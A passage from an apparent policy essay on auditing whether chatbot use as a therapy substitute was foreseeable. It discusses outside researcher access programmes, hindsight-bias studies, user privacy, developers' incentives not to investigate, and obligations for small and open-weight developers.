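> Our conclusion is negative. We have reasonable assurance that using the product as a substitute for therapy was a foreseeable use at launch on 1 March 2026. We have limited assurance that between 1% and 3% of adult users now use it this way. We reach no conclusion about minors. We did not examine whether the use causes harm.

The auditor would then recommend adding the use to the register, dropping the advert, testing long conversations about depression before the next update, and collecting evidence on teenagers within a fixed period. The corrected entry should include the date of the correction and the fact that the evidence already existed at launch.

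### How far outsiders can check today

No arrangement announced so far would let an outsider carry out that whole audit. Anthropic (2026) describes the closest, a pilot in which three institutions studied how people use Claude: Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

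The researchers had considerable freedom to publish. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and details that might help people break its rules. In each study, Anthropic altered or removed some categories, fewer than 5%, because they described ways around its safeguards. It told the researchers which ones and why.

The pilot covered patterns of use. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Oxford's early results link warmth in Claude's replies to more positive feelings among users, which is relevant to companionship but does not measure it. METR studied how much time coding agents save. None of the three set out to measure whether people use AI in place of therapy.

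As an audit, the pilot would also fall short of the DSA's data access rules. The researchers saw only totals for each category, so they could not check labels against the conversations behind them. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive and has not decided how far to expand it. But it commissioned an outside privacy audit from Imperial College London, and that audit could be a useful model for later studies.

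Two newer arrangements give outsiders deeper access, but mainly to study what models can do, how they work and whether they behave as intended. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Neither arrangement seems to have produced a study of companionship or therapy so far.

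The DSA may help from January 2027, when approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. Unlike the voluntary arrangements, this is a legal right. Its value for studying companionship will depend largely on whether it covers ordinary chat.

### Hindsight bias

An auditor who knows that a user died may find almost any warning sign obvious. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this effect on 76 Stanford undergraduates. They told some students that a city was deciding whether to pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator to prevent a possible $1 million flood. The precaution was worth paying for if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. The other students received nearly the same evidence, but it was presented as a trial held after the city had declined to hire an operator and a flood had occurred.

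Of the students who did not know about the flood, 24% (6 of 25) would have hired the operator. Of those who knew about it, 57% (29 of 51) held the city liable for not hiring one. In half of the trials, the judge warned about hindsight and asked the students to imagine other outcomes, but this made almost no difference: 56% found liability with the warning and 58% without it. The students decided alone and heard nothing about the burden of proof, so the effect might be larger or smaller in a real jury. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports more promising results for an instruction to jurors.

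A dated register is a partial remedy, because it records what the developer knew before anyone was hurt. The auditor could also give the pre-incident documents to a colleague who doesn't know what happened and ask which uses they would expect. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that earlier studies had some success in reducing hindsight bias when people had to write down reasons for other outcomes. Before reaching a verdict, an auditor could therefore write out the best case that the use was unforeseeable.

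An auditor shouldn't simply adopt the developer's estimate from before release, because it may also have been wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate the chance of things that have not happened yet.

### Users' privacy

Someone has to compare the labels with real conversations to find out whether the classifier works, even though people who confide in a chatbot did not agree to have an auditor read their messages. This privacy objection is strongest for therapy, where the conversations that matter most to the audit are also the most private.

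The auditor can reduce the intrusion by asking users for permission, removing names, and reading a small sample on the developer's premises without taking copies. But people who give permission may confide less than others, and removing details can hide whether someone has a therapist. For very rare uses, a random sample large enough to find the cases the classifier missed would expose many unrelated conversations, so it would be better to start with donated and simulated conversations and add a small check on real messages. If the safeguards prevent adequate validation, the auditor should lower the assurance level.

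### The incentive not to look

A developer's lawyers may advise against studying sensitive uses because the results could later be used in court. This is a serious problem under rules that depend on actual knowledge, but a smaller one in product liability, where constructive knowledge counts.

An audit can further reduce the incentive to avoid investigating uses if missing evidence counts against the developer. A company that never studied whether people use its model in place of therapy could not then support a claim that this use was unforeseeable, and customers or regulators would see that the claim was unsupported. This works only if the audit is compulsory or customers insist on it, since a company that prefers not to investigate can also decline a voluntary audit.

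Lawmakers could go further and prevent registers from being used as evidence in court. The United States does something similar for certain safety reports that hospitals share with specialist organisations. Developers would probably write more honest registers, but bereaved families could lose some of their best evidence. A narrower protection seems better, where listing a use would not by itself prove that the developer intended it. The developer would no longer be legally worse off just for learning about a use, but a court could still ask what it did afterwards.

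Auditors also have a reason not to look, because the company they examine is their client. X replaced its auditor, and regulators could reasonably require any company that does so to publish its reasons and the previous auditor's unresolved findings.

### Small and open-weight developers

A start-up with five employees can't afford a random national survey, and a standard that required one would favour the largest companies. The start-up can still use other people's evidence, including public surveys, competitors' risk assessments and the safety reports on the model it builds on. It can also sort its own logs fairly cheaply. For most small products, a short register and limited assurance would be enough. A companion app for teenagers should face stricter demands even if it has only 5,000 users, because the possible harm is severe.

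Developers of open-weight models usually have no logs, so they cannot validate a classifier on their users' conversations or count how many of those users are minors. They can ask hosting companies for usage totals, follow public forums, and look at the modified versions of their models that people publish. If many of those versions are for romantic roleplay, the developer has good evidence of that use.

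A developer that can neither see nor block what people do with its model will rarely be able to prove that a use is not foreseeable. An entry in a register of foreseeable uses records what the developer expects. It does not oblige the developer to prevent the use, so it does not make the developer responsible for everything people do with the model. The developer could still test how the model responds to someone who treats it as a companion or therapist, and publish the results for the companies that build on it.
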